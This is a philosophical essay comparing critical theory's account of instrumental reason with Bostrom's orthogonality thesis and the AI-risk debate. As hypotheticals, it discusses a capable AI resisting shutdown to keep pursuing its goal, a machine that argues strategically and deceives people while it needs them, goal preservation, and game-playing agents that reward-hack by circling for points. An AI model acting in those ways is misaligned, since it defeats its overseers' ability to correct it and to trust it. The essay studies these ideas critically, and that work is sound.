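Habermas looked for the missing criterion in ordinary conversation. *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) distinguishes two ways of getting other people to do something. In communicative action, a speaker tries to reach agreement by giving reasons that the listener is free to reject. In strategic action, a speaker tries to get a result, whether by threats, payment or deception. Strategic action can be innocent, as when two people haggle over a used car and each knows what the other is doing. An advertiser who poses as a friend is also acting strategically, but this works only while the customer doesn't notice.

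A speaker who wants real agreement claims truth, rightness and truthfulness all at once. Habermas calls these validity claims and illustrates them with a professor who asks a student in a seminar to bring a glass of water. The student could dispute the truth of what the professor assumed by answering that the nearest tap is too far away to get back before the class ends. The student could also dispute the rightness of the request by saying that professors have no business treating students as servants, or dispute the professor's truthfulness by accusing the professor of only wanting to humiliate somebody in front of the class. A professor who is acting communicatively owes an answer to any of these objections, but one who instead threatens to fail the student is no longer trying to convince them.

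Habermas replied to the problem that had defeated Horkheimer, which was how anyone can argue rationally about ends. He pointed out that people dispute the rightness of one another's demands every day and expect reasons when they do. His account did not depend on a rational order in the universe. A norm is valid, in his view, if everyone it affects could accept it in a free discussion, where only the "force of the better argument" counts. He thought that anyone who argues seriously already presupposes this standard, and that even liars depend on it, because a lie works only on listeners who expect the truth.

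The argument proves less than Habermas needed. Lying depends on a general habit of honesty, but that habit need not extend to everyone. A nobleman could spend his life giving careful reasons to other nobles and only orders to his serfs without contradicting himself. To condemn him, Habermas needs the further premise that the serfs are owed reasons too. Most people today accept that premise, and a society that promises equality has already committed itself to it, but it is a moral commitment that does not follow from the practice of talking alone.

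### Where instrumental reason belongs

No modern society could settle everything by discussion. A shopper doesn't have to persuade the baker that she deserves bread; she only has to pay for it. Habermas calls the market and the state bureaucracy the "system", in which money and administrative power coordinate people who may never have agreed on anything. He contrasts it with the "lifeworld", the shared background of meanings and relationships that people draw on when they bring up children, maintain friendships or argue about politics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted theorists to look at every complex society in both ways. Participants understand the lifeworld from the inside, while an economist can often see effects of the market that no buyer or seller intended.

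Habermas argued that in modern society the system colonises the lifeworld. By this he meant that money and power spread into activities that depend on people understanding one another, where they do damage or meet resistance. In one of his examples, welfare law, a woman who loses her job and her health has to redescribe her life in an office's categories. The office then sends her money, which may only partly address her trouble. Habermas thought that welfare law gave people freedom and took some of it away at the same time, but he did not want to abolish the payments.

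Instrumental reason is therefore legitimate in its place and harmful where it replaces agreement among people. A hospital harms nobody by calculating the cheapest way to buy bandages. If it uses the same kind of calculation to decide who gets the last bed, patients and their families may object that the rule is unfair, and an accurate calculation does not settle that objection. This criticism is far more usable than the one in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. A critic of AI companies, for example, can accept an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe and still ask who agreed to run the risk. A later Habermasian study of existential-risk talk takes a similar approach.

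Nancy Fraser objected in 1985 that Habermas had drawn the boundary between system and lifeworld in the wrong place. He put paid work in the system and the family in the lifeworld, as though work were about producing things and the family about raising people. Fraser replied that bringing up children is also work, mostly unpaid and mostly done by women, and that money and power operate within families too. A husband who controls the bank account can get his way without persuading his wife. Habermas also worried about the state's intrusion into the family, but some wives can leave a violent husband only because a welfare office will pay their rent.

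Fraser is right about families, and her objection applies to any attempt to sort whole institutions into safe and dangerous ones. But the distinction between reaching agreement and getting results still holds, and Fraser in effect uses it herself when she points out that the husband gets his way without convincing anyone. A critic who borrows from Habermas does better to look at how people settle a particular matter than at which side of the boundary it falls on.

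### Is a different technology possible?

Habermas had worked out much of this earlier, in a dispute with Marcuse. Marcuse suggested in *One-Dimensional Man* that scientists in a free society would form different concepts of nature and even establish different facts. People, who now treat nature as raw material, would treat it as a partner. Habermas answered in "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'", a 1968 essay dedicated to Marcuse on his seventieth birthday.

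Habermas argued that people must act successfully on the world to stay alive, and that technology extends this action. People first built tools to strengthen or replace their hands and legs, then the body's supply of energy, then the senses, and finally the brain. On this view, the project of technical control did not begin with capitalism, and a revolution could not replace it, at least while people keep their present bodies and must work to live. Habermas thought Marcuse's idea of meeting nature as a partner confused technology with communication. An engineer who loves a river still needs to know how fast it flows to build a bridge over it, and the river can't object to the plan.

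Like Marcuse, Habermas believed that technical thinking had become an ideology, because governments presented political choices as problems for experts and left citizens with nothing to discuss. But while Marcuse objected to technical reason itself, Habermas objected to its use on questions that citizens ought to settle by argument.

Habermas has the stronger argument about science. Marcuse never gave a convincing example of a fact that only a liberated physicist could discover, and the physics that determines whether a bridge collapses is the same under capitalism and socialism. But Habermas was too quick to conclude that, because all technology aims at successful control, there is no alternative to the technology we have. Engineers can usually control a thing in several ways, and somebody has to choose among them.

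Feenberg built his theory on that choice. He argues that technical requirements rarely settle a design completely, so designers decide the rest according to somebody's interests or values. Once the design becomes standard, later engineers learn it as good practice and forget that anyone chose it. He calls such a standard a technical code.

Feenberg's best example, in *Questioning Technology* (1999), is the boiler of the American steamboat. Early boilers often exploded when they grew old or when crews pushed them too hard. The city of Philadelphia consulted experts about safer designs in 1816, and in the 1830s the Franklin Institute studied the problem for Congress and recommended rules. Boilermakers and shipowners resisted because safer boilers cost more, and they could point out that passengers kept buying tickets. Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852. By then, according to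 Feenberg, about 5,000 people had died in steamboat accidents. The accident rate then fell sharply. Engineers eventually wrote the safety requirements into their own uniform codes, and people now see a thick boiler wall as ordinary engineering rather than a political demand.

In 1852 Congress changed how safe a boiler had to be to count as a proper boiler. The physics of steam stayed the same, and engineers worked as competently under the new standard as under the old one. Feenberg concludes that people can redesign technology democratically without waiting for a new science. He thereby answers Habermas on technology but gives up Marcuse's grander hope of a new science. He also answers those who defend an existing machine by saying that its design is simply the efficient one, since the cheap boiler was efficient only if passenger deaths were left out of the calculation.

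Feenberg's example does not show that democratic control usually works well, and the public in it waited a long time, 36 years, for safety valves. The example also depends on learning from accidents. Legislators in 1852 had a long record of explosions to study, and those explosions had left most of the country unharmed. People who accept the last premise of the AI-risk argument, that one failure could be irreversible, believe that society may not get a chance to learn from that failure and try again. They could still use Feenberg's main point, because they too want the public to demand safer designs from companies that would rather not pay for them.

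### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Weizenbaum, who had fled Berlin with his Jewish family at thirteen, helped General Electric automate cheque processing for the Bank of America before joining MIT in 1963. He came to the critique through his own program, ELIZA, which he described in 1966 and which held typed conversations in English. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) explains that ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords in its dictionary, then applied a rule for the most important one to turn the sentence into a reply. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" above "I", for example, because people who complain about everybody usually have somebody in mind. The program could then ask who in particular the user was thinking of.

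Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can adopt "the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". A user who typed that she was unhappy might get a question about why.

The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* recounts how Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program, began using it and soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that even a short encounter with a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The historian Sarasin (2022), in *Schlecht gealtert* ("Badly Aged"), objects that Weizenbaum never gave evidence for this, and finds his surprise a little feigned. The objection has some merit, since Weizenbaum had proposed in a 1962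 article that the success of an apparently intelligent program be measured by the percentage of observers it fooled, multiplied by how long they stayed fooled.

The secretary's request for privacy is weak evidence of delusion. ELIZA's users typed on a machine that printed the whole conversation, and a person may want to keep a diary private without supposing that it understands her. Weizenbaum had better reason to be alarmed by the experts. Some of his colleagues, along with the astronomer Carl Sagan, looked forward to cheap automated therapy for everyone. Weizenbaum wondered what they thought a therapist did, if they believed a program that didn't understand the patient could do it.

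### Deciding and choosing

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum turned this worry into a general argument. "Instrumental reason can make decisions," he wrote, "but there is all the difference between deciding and choosing." Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises Weizenbaum's "deciding" as something a person could ultimately program. Choosing requires judgment, which can include emotion and other things that are hard to measure. A bank's computer decides on a loan by comparing an income with a threshold, but a person chose to use a threshold and where to set it.

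Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these might even be correct. He still held that "they ought not be given such tasks", because computers would always reach their verdicts on grounds that no human being should accept. This is an unusual position for a critic of AI, since building better machines would not refute it. On the same page he also made a milder argument, that since we do not "now" know how to make computers wise, we ought not "now" to give them tasks that demand wisdom. If somebody did build a wise computer, the milder argument would no longer apply, but under the stronger one, even that machine should not be used in court.

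Weizenbaum's best reason for the stronger claim is in a 1972 article. He wrote that when a computer issues a verdict, no human is responsible any longer for "what the machine says", so nobody has a basis on which to challenge it. In Habermas's terms, a defendant can dispute a judge's facts, the fairness of the rule she applies or her honesty, and the judge has to answer. A defendant who faces only a computer's output has nobody to argue with, which is domination in the critical theorists' sense.

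Weizenbaum thought this holds "always and necessarily", which is doubtful. A court using computers could still require a human official to answer for each verdict and to reverse it when an objection succeeds. Current chatbots also give reasons on request, although Berry (2024) warns in *Judging Computation* that people often cannot follow how such a system actually reached its answer. Human judges have hidden motives too. The argument therefore supports keeping someone answerable for important decisions, but it does not show that computers must be excluded from them.

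Weizenbaum's predictions about what machines could do have held up less well. Angus (1979) reports in *Wisdom and Machines* that Weizenbaum regarded ELIZA as the solution to a narrow problem and thought no general solution was possible because everyday talk depends too much on context. Today's language models converse on almost any subject, so critics can no longer rely on machines failing to keep up a conversation, though the models may lack understanding in some deeper sense.

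### The imperialism of instrumental reason

Weizenbaum called his last chapter "Against the Imperialism of Instrumental Reason", and he insisted that he opposed the imperialism, not reason itself. The metaphor closely resembles the colonisation that Habermas described five years later. An empire takes over territory that belongs to others, so the metaphor commits Weizenbaum, like Habermas, to the view that calculation has a proper territory of its own.

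Weizenbaum's example comes from the Vietnam War. According to University of St Andrews lecture slides on his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but did not feel able to oppose it on moral grounds, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. Weizenbaum was probably thinking of the Jason group, professors who secretly advised the Pentagon. In 1966 they outlined a system of sensors, aircraft, mines and bombs to stop troops and supplies from reaching South Vietnam. According to Science for the People, an organisation of radical scientists, the Pentagon expanded this system into the "automated battlefield", which kept American casualties low while the devastation of Indochina continued.

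The scientists objected that bombing was a poor means. That objection invites the question of what to do instead, and they had a suggestion ready. Nobody in the exchange had to ask whether the United States should be killing these people at all. The scientists may have judged that officials would ignore a moral protest but might listen to a technical one. If mines had replaced the bombing, they might have saved lives. But the Pentagon could use the new system alongside the bombs, and experts who had accepted the purpose of the war had little basis for objecting when it did.

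Weizenbaum's remedy was that scientists must learn to say "No!" The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem thought this naive. Sarasin reports that Lem argued the danger lay in global power structures, and that appeals to scientists' consciences distracted from it. The Vietnam example partly supports Lem, because if one professor had refused, the Pentagon would have gone to another. It would have had more trouble if most people with the necessary skill had refused, so Weizenbaum's advice works better as a call to organise than as a rule for private conduct.

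### How much came from Horkheimer?

Sarasin finds that Weizenbaum refers to Horkheimer by name and derives his central thesis from Horkheimer's critique of instrumental reason. Weizenbaum complains that computer systems have turned meaning entirely into function, and that language, and reason with it, has become a mere instrument for affecting things and events. Horkheimer had made almost the same complaint about language in *Eclipse of Reason*, when there were hardly any computers.

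But Horkheimer was only one of several influences on Weizenbaum. *Judging Computation* lists him beside the historian of technology Lewis Mumford, the philosopher Hannah Arendt and half a dozen others. The contrast in Weizenbaum's subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*, owes at least as much to Arendt as to Horkheimer. Weizenbaum quotes her remark that the American officials who ran the Vietnam War "did not judge; they calculated", and Berry thinks her work clearly influenced him.

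Weizenbaum also left out most of the Frankfurt School's social theory. Angus, reviewing the book from a position close to the school's, complained that Weizenbaum describes the effects of instrumental reason without explaining why it prevails. Horkheimer and Adorno had at least traced it to market exchange. Angus also wondered what Weizenbaum meant by judgment. If it means staying faithful to the context a word or idea belongs to, it would rule out invention, because inventors carry ideas from one context to another.

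The complaint about judgment is fair, and Weizenbaum never really answered it. The complaint about society is a little too strong. Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski, an East German computer scientist who knew him, recalls in *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason* (2023) that he used to say, "I am not an AI critic. I am a critic of society." Weizenbaum's own book contains at least the start of a social explanation. He argued that computers arrived just in time to rescue institutions that would otherwise have had to change or collapse under their workload. His cheque-processing project fits the pattern. Americans wrote four billion cheques in 1943 and eight billion in 1952, and bankers could not have kept handling them by hand for much longer. The computer allowed the banks to carry on as before. Weizenbaum did not say who gained from such rescues, which is where a Frankfurt theorist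 would have started.

| Author | Where the fault lies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Horkheimer and Adorno | Reason that aims only at control, in a society that rewards it | Reason that reflects on its own limits, with no worked-out programme |
| Marcuse | Technical reason itself, which suits domination | A different science and technology in a free society |
| Habermas | Money, power and expertise in place of agreement | Stronger public discussion, with limits on the market and bureaucracy |
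| Feenberg | Designs that favour some interests and pass for neutral | Redesign, with a say for the people affected |
| Weizenbaum | People who hand over questions of judgment to calculation | Refusal by scientists, and no computers in tasks that demand wisdom |

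## Can a machine reason well about means and badly about ends?

Weizenbaum thought that a computer could decide but never choose. Bostrom's case for AI risk depends on a similar separation. His dangerous machine is superb at working out how to reach its goal, but that skill doesn't lead it to assess whether the goal is worth reaching. Critical theorists had described people and institutions in much the same way since the 1940s. They and Bostrom seem to mean the same kind of reasoning, but they draw very different lessons from it. Some philosophers doubt that a machine could reason this way and still be dangerous.

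### Two definitions of one skill

For Horkheimer, subjective reason meant estimating probabilities and fitting means to an end already settled. His wartime essay *The End of Reason* summed it up as the "optimum adaptation of means to ends" and compared it to an adding machine. Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning matches this almost part for part. Predicting is estimating probabilities, planning is choosing means, and in both definitions the end is set outside the reasoning.

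Horkheimer was criticizing what people had come to accept as reason, while Bostrom wanted to forecast what a machine would do. For that forecast, how well the machine can achieve its goals matters more than whether the goals are worth achieving.

Horkheimer and Bostrom also treat survival differently. When Horkheimer's subjective reasoners think about ends at all, they check whether an aim helps to preserve them or the community they depend on. Bostrom's machine need not value its own survival in itself. It would try to survive for the sake of its goal, and it could accept being scrapped if a copy with the same goal took over. Bostrom's machine is the purer case of reasoning only about means, since people who calculate for their own survival will usually avoid destroying what they depend on.

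Bostrom recognizes that "reason" can mean more than skill at choosing means. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares normally about his future pains, except those that fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, saying only that the man could plan impeccably, and so be highly intelligent, while lacking "some kind of sensitivity to 'objective reason'" that full rationality might require.

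Bostrom uses the same phrase as Horkheimer, but he is discussing Parfit and needs only the modest idea that some preferences may be irrational in themselves. Horkheimer's objective reason was a rational order in the world, in which human purposes had a place. Still, both uses concern whether reason can judge ends. Horkheimer devoted a book to that question, while Bostrom sets it aside in a few lines by wording his thesis so that he does not have to answer it.

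### The paperclip maximiser, described twice

In Bostrom's vocabulary, the paperclip maximiser is a system with one final goal. It predicts what would follow from each plan open to it and picks the one with the highest expected number of paperclips. Steel, electricity, its owners' trust and even their bodies matter to it only because they raise or lower that number. It can reason without mistakes and pursue its goal competently, but its makers gave it the wrong goal.

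In Horkheimer's vocabulary, the paperclip-making machine has only subjective reason. It takes its end for granted and treats everything it meets, including people, as mere "material", his word for what modern industry had made of the world. Its end is also odd, because a paperclip is itself a means. People use paperclips to hold together papers that somebody will read. If the machine goes on making paperclips after the last reader has died, they no longer serve that purpose. Horkheimer thought people had done something similar when they stopped working for salvation and began to pursue "work for work's sake, profit for profit's sake, power for power's sake".

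The two descriptions agree about what happens but disagree about what went wrong. Bostrom would say that the machine had a bad goal, and that the same design with a good goal could be a great benefit. Horkheimer would say that the machine could not question its goal, and he would make the same complaint about a machine told to cure cancer. Most cancer patients would care more about whether the machine's goal was good. But someone has to choose that goal, and a skill only in finding means can't help with the choice.

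### Could it exist, and would it be reasoning?

People who find the paperclip story absurd may be denying that such a machine could exist, or they may be denying that its behavior counts as rational. The two objections are easy to confuse because "no intelligent being would do anything so stupid" could express either. Only the first matters to P2, the premise that high capability does not guarantee good goals. A machine that can outplan everybody could do the same harm whether or not it counts as truly rational.

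Horkheimer denied that reasoning well about means and badly about ends deserves to be called reason. He thought that modern people had mistaken working out means, a limited part of reason, for the whole. But he had little ground for denying that a machine could reason this way, since he thought he saw people doing so all around him. He remarks in *The End of Reason* that when dictators appeal to reason, they mean that they have the most tanks. They were rational enough to build the tanks, and they expect others to be "rational enough to yield to them". Horkheimer despised this use of the word, but he did not think the tanks would fail.

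Juliette, the criminal heroine of a novel by the Marquis de Sade, is even closer to Bostrom's machine. Horkheimer and Adorno devote much of a chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* to her. She "loves systems and logic" and reasons skilfully. She advises a would-be criminal to reflect on the plan for several days, consider every consequence, weigh the dangers as soberly as if discovery were certain, and practise looking calm. Horkheimer and Adorno find this advice uncomfortably similar to Immanuel Kant's remarks on self-mastery. They conclude that reason, once it sets no goals of its own, "could be harnessed to any end".

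Juliette reasons well about means and badly about ends, which is very nearly the orthogonality thesis with a human example. She is fictional, so she is evidence only to the extent that readers find her believable, but most readers have met milder versions of her. Horkheimer could add that a fuller kind of reason, which also judges ends, would have ruled out her crimes. This would not reassure anyone about AI, because engineers who set out to build skill at reaching goals are building the narrower kind.

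Horkheimer and Bostrom can therefore both be right, but their remaining disagreement over the word "intelligence" has some practical importance. The word is a term of praise, so a company that promises to build as much intelligence as possible seems to promise something good. If the company instead promised the greatest possible skill at achieving any end at all, more people would want to know in advance which ends it had in mind.

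### How Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom first warns against judging machines by people. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, but their brains were nearly identical in structure, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of minds that could exist. Even if every clever person we have met cared about food, friends or reputation, an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

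This gives us a reason not to expect human motives, but a critic can still object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good and that the discovery would move it to act. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs move people to act only in combination with a desire. If he was right, the objection fails. Many philosophers reject Hume's view, however, so Bostrom offers three ways the thesis could be true without it, only one of which needs to be possible. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without forming the beliefs that would move it. Or its makers might build it so differently from us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, although it still steers reliably towards some outcome.

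Bostrom allows some exceptions to his thesis that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception rules out a highly intelligent machine whose final goal is to make paperclips.

The defence works, but it establishes only a possibility. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates two claims that defenders of the thesis tend to blur. The first is that high intelligence can be combined with almost any set of motivations. The second is that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any of them. The post criticises Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who defended the thesis, for arguing only against the view that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with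 one of a few goals. Someone can easily reject that extreme view and still think that machines trained by people, on human writing, will probably have fairly human goals.

Bostrom's arguments do not rule out that a paperclip maximiser is possible but very unlikely, like a coin landing on its edge. The case for a serious risk therefore also depends on P4, the premise that nobody can yet reliably give such systems the intended goals.

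### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the orthogonality thesis but deny that it can support the argument for AI risk. They reduce that argument to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the argument is invalid because "intelligence" means something different in each premise. In the first, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, at a much higher level. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching whatever goal one happens to have.

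Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, it no longer seems true that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to think this a waste of a life. A machine that greatly exceeds human beings in nearly every kind of thinking should be able to do at least as much.

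Both premises could instead be about instrumental intelligence. Programs that play the board game Go already beat every human player, and they threaten nobody. To become dangerous, such a program would have to recognize possibilities beyond the board, such as bribing its opponent or being switched off. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame and regard it as a mark of general intelligence. In their example, people who fear AI expect a vastly improved Go program to be able to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but apparently not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon see no reason why its insight should stop there, and write that the line "seems to be arbitrary".

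The line between reasoning about means and reasoning about ends is less arbitrary than the critics suppose. A Go program can't win once somebody has switched it off. That fact is useful to a program trained only to win, because a program that overlooked it would win fewer games. The thought that other things matter more than Go is not a prediction about what would happen, and acting on it would not help the program win.

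Müller and Cannon's own illustration supports this reply. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general redefines the problem only to win, and she can do that brilliantly without ever asking whether the war is just. Weizenbaum's scientists, who wanted landmines in place of carpet bombing, redefined their problem in the same limited way.

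Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They would not call such an AI superintelligence, but they concede most of what people worried about AI risk need for their argument, because the paperclip maximiser is a highly capable instrumental AI.

### Would a clever machine change its mind?

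In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and leaves open how often it would, but he doubts that the reflection would change much. Suppose the paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Preserving ecosystems will nearly always produce fewer, so the machine reasons clearly and still keeps its original goal.

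Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise, containing 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its own goal because doing so yields more paperclips. Machines can therefore change their final goals, but they may do so for reasons that have nothing to do with ethics.

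The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not look beyond its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more than office supplies. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of the paperclip kind are possible, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

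Häggström also says he would be wrong only if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but can't rule it out, so he concludes that the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Even if it were true, it might not protect human beings. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine might replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

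In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung starts by distinguishing knowing what is right from caring about it. He points out that the orthogonality thesis concerns goals, so it is compatible with a machine being superb at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only to make paperclips. It could probably revise that goal, but it would usually have no instrumental reason to, because the revision would be a loss by the standard of its current goal.

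Dung also addresses the last of Häggström's demanding conditions, which philosophers call moral internalism. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65 per cent of those who work on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. An argument that superintelligence must be good can therefore start from premises that many specialists take seriously.

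Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists usually accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent advice and never feel any pull to follow it. They deny only that she is making genuine moral judgements when she says "I ought to". If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalists can conclude that it did not sincerely mean what it said, which Dung remarks is "not comforting". Horkheimer could likewise refuse to call the machine's thinking "reason", but that would not stop the machine.

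### What is left of the dispute

Müller and Cannon are right that writers on AI risk slide between two meanings of "intelligence", but they are wrong to call the argument for AI risk invalid, because one can state both premises in terms of instrumental intelligence. Häggström and Dung also have a good argument that greater intelligence will not change a machine's final goal, but it depends on the machine having a single fixed goal and judging everything by it.

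Humans do not obviously meet this condition. Dung suggests that our final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is doubtful, since a hunger striker still feels hungry but puts a cause above eating. Häggström wonders whether people have final goals at all. He treats our habit of trying out one aim after another as a symptom of confusion, and his closest human example of a maximiser's dedication is an addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin.

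A critical theorist could accept Häggström's description and reverse his verdict. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict. A woman torn between her career and her sick father has to work out which matters more, because she has no master goal that would reduce the question to calculation. What Häggström calls confusion may be what makes it possible to reason about ends at all. On this view, a machine with a perfectly clear final goal lacks something that people have, even if it is more efficient.

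Whether engineers will build machines with such goals is an engineering question that no definition of intelligence can settle. Dung finds some evidence that they could. In reinforcement learning, engineers can train a system to excel at almost any result they choose to reward. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of playing the game as their designers intended. But Dung leaves open whether training with just any reward could produce skill at a wide range of difficult real-world tasks. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suspects that sensitivity to evidence and to ethical considerations may develop together, so that it would be hard to remove the second without damaging the first. If Railton is right, a very capable machine would tend to acquire moral abilities by default, but Dung would still want to know whether it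 cared about the moral considerations it recognized.

### Can a machine argue without listening?

A follower of Habermas could object that this debate leaves out language. To plan among people, a machine has to talk with them, and talking well means giving reasons and asking for them. A machine that learns to do this can recognize a good objection, so when someone eventually objects to its goal, it will be able to tell that it has no good answer. On this view, a machine can't master the exchange of reasons and remain closed to reasons itself.

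But Habermas himself distinguished communicative action from strategic action, in which a speaker uses words to get a result. A machine that argues only strategically would predict which reasons will convince a given listener and then use those. This takes detailed knowledge of what people find reasonable, but the machine need not accept any of it, much as a skilled fraudster can understand exactly why his victims value honesty without valuing it himself.

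Habermas's example of a professor who asks a student to fetch a glass of water helps show how far such a machine could remain closed to reasons. If the machine were the professor and the student said that the tap was too far away, it would have good reason to listen, because a planner with false beliefs about taps will fail. If the student said that professors have no business treating students as servants, the machine would look for whatever reply would get it the water. If the student doubted its sincerity, it would try to appear sincere. The machine would therefore respond to reasons about what is true, but treat reasons about what is right only as facts about its listeners. The objection is correct that no competent agent can ignore reasons altogether, but such an agent must heed only the reasons that help it reach its goal.

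Habermas also argued in the 1980s that nobody can give up communicative action for good without damaging themselves, because people form and keep their identities by reaching understanding with others. That is plausible for human beings, who grow up depending on people who talk to them and care for them. A machine that got its goal from a training process may have no such dependence. If so, it would lose nothing by treating every conversation as a negotiation. It would need people's trust to deceive them, as Habermas says liars do, but only while it still needed their help.

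A machine trained on human conversation might still pick up the habit of answering objections honestly, as children often do, and that habit might come to govern what it does. Railton hopes for much the same thing. Researchers could not confirm that this had happened through conversation alone, because a purely strategic speaker would try to give the same answers whenever sounding honest served its purpose.

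### Moral cultivation in Mou Zongsan

Both sides have so far assumed that skill and goodness are separate and may or may not go together. Anna Greenspan questions this assumption in "Mou Zongsan and AI Ethics", a chapter previewed in Urbanomic's *China AI* (2023). She begins with Norbert Wiener, who compared intelligent machines to magic that "grants you what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". His examples include the story of the monkey's paw, in which a poor family wishes for money and receives an insurance payment for their dead son. Greenspan places such fears within the Abrahamic religions, which link knowledge with disobedience in the story of Adam and Eve. In a fuller version of the chapter's opening, also from Urbanomic, she restates the orthogonality thesis as the claim that instrumental and objective rationality "are not intrinsically united". She asks how AI ethics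 would change if it started from a different picture of the cosmos.

Her account of where the fear comes from is too narrow, because people outside the Abrahamic religions could also worry about getting exactly what they asked for. Wiener's other main example, Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who can't stop an enchanted broom from fetching water, goes back to Lucian, a pagan satirist of the second century. The Greeks also told of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

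The Confucian philosopher Mou Zongsan (1909–1995) spent much of his life answering Kant. He held that the basic form of mind is a moral awareness, which everyone has and which people develop through practice. In his view, the detached understanding that classifies and calculates comes later, when the moral mind deliberately restricts itself in order to study the world. Mou valued science and wanted China to have more of it, but he thought calculation should remain subject to the moral mind. He drew on the Ming dynasty thinker Wang Yangming, who taught that people who claim to know what is right but fail to do it do not yet know it.

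On this view the paperclip maximiser is not very intelligent, because it lacks the most important part of intelligence. This is close to Horkheimer's complaint, but Mou says more about how people might acquire what is missing, since a Confucian can point to a long discipline of study, ritual and self-examination. Dung's reply to the internalists also applies to this account as a prediction about machines. If real knowledge includes acting well, a machine can lack real knowledge and still be extremely good at achieving its goals. Mou also assumed that every human being already has moral awareness that can be cultivated, and nobody has shown that a machine begins with anything similar.

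Bostrom's theory allows for a machine that cultivates itself. One exception he gives to the rule that agents protect their goals is an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by certain values, such as compassion. Such a machine would have a reason to examine its motives and change them. But it would have to get that goal from its makers or from training, because on Bostrom's account intelligence alone would not supply it.

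## Is the idea of existential risk itself a product of instrumental reason?

Several critics say that people who warn about the paperclip maximiser judge every plan by one number, much as it does. They point to a calculation in Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that seems to make a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction worth more than almost anything else a person could do.

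Bostrom's more cautious version leaves out space travel and digital minds. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, that a billion people can live on it at any one time, and that each lives for about a century. Then 10<sup>16</sup> people are still to come. Now suppose that some policy lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10<sup>-8</sup>. Its expected value is:

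10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives

That is a hundred million lives, or in Bostrom's words "at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives".

The multiplication is right, but the inputs are open to challenge. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes the passage in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, at the start of a series arguing that people have inflated such estimates. One way to do this is to ignore later dangers. Bostrom's figure holds only if the policy lowers the total risk over the billion years, and a policy that gets people safely through this century still leaves them exposed to the dangers of the next. If the risk were 1 per cent in every later century, humanity would last about another hundred centuries on average, and 10<sup>11</sup> people would live instead of 10<sup>16</sup>. The same policy would then be worth about a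 thousand lives.

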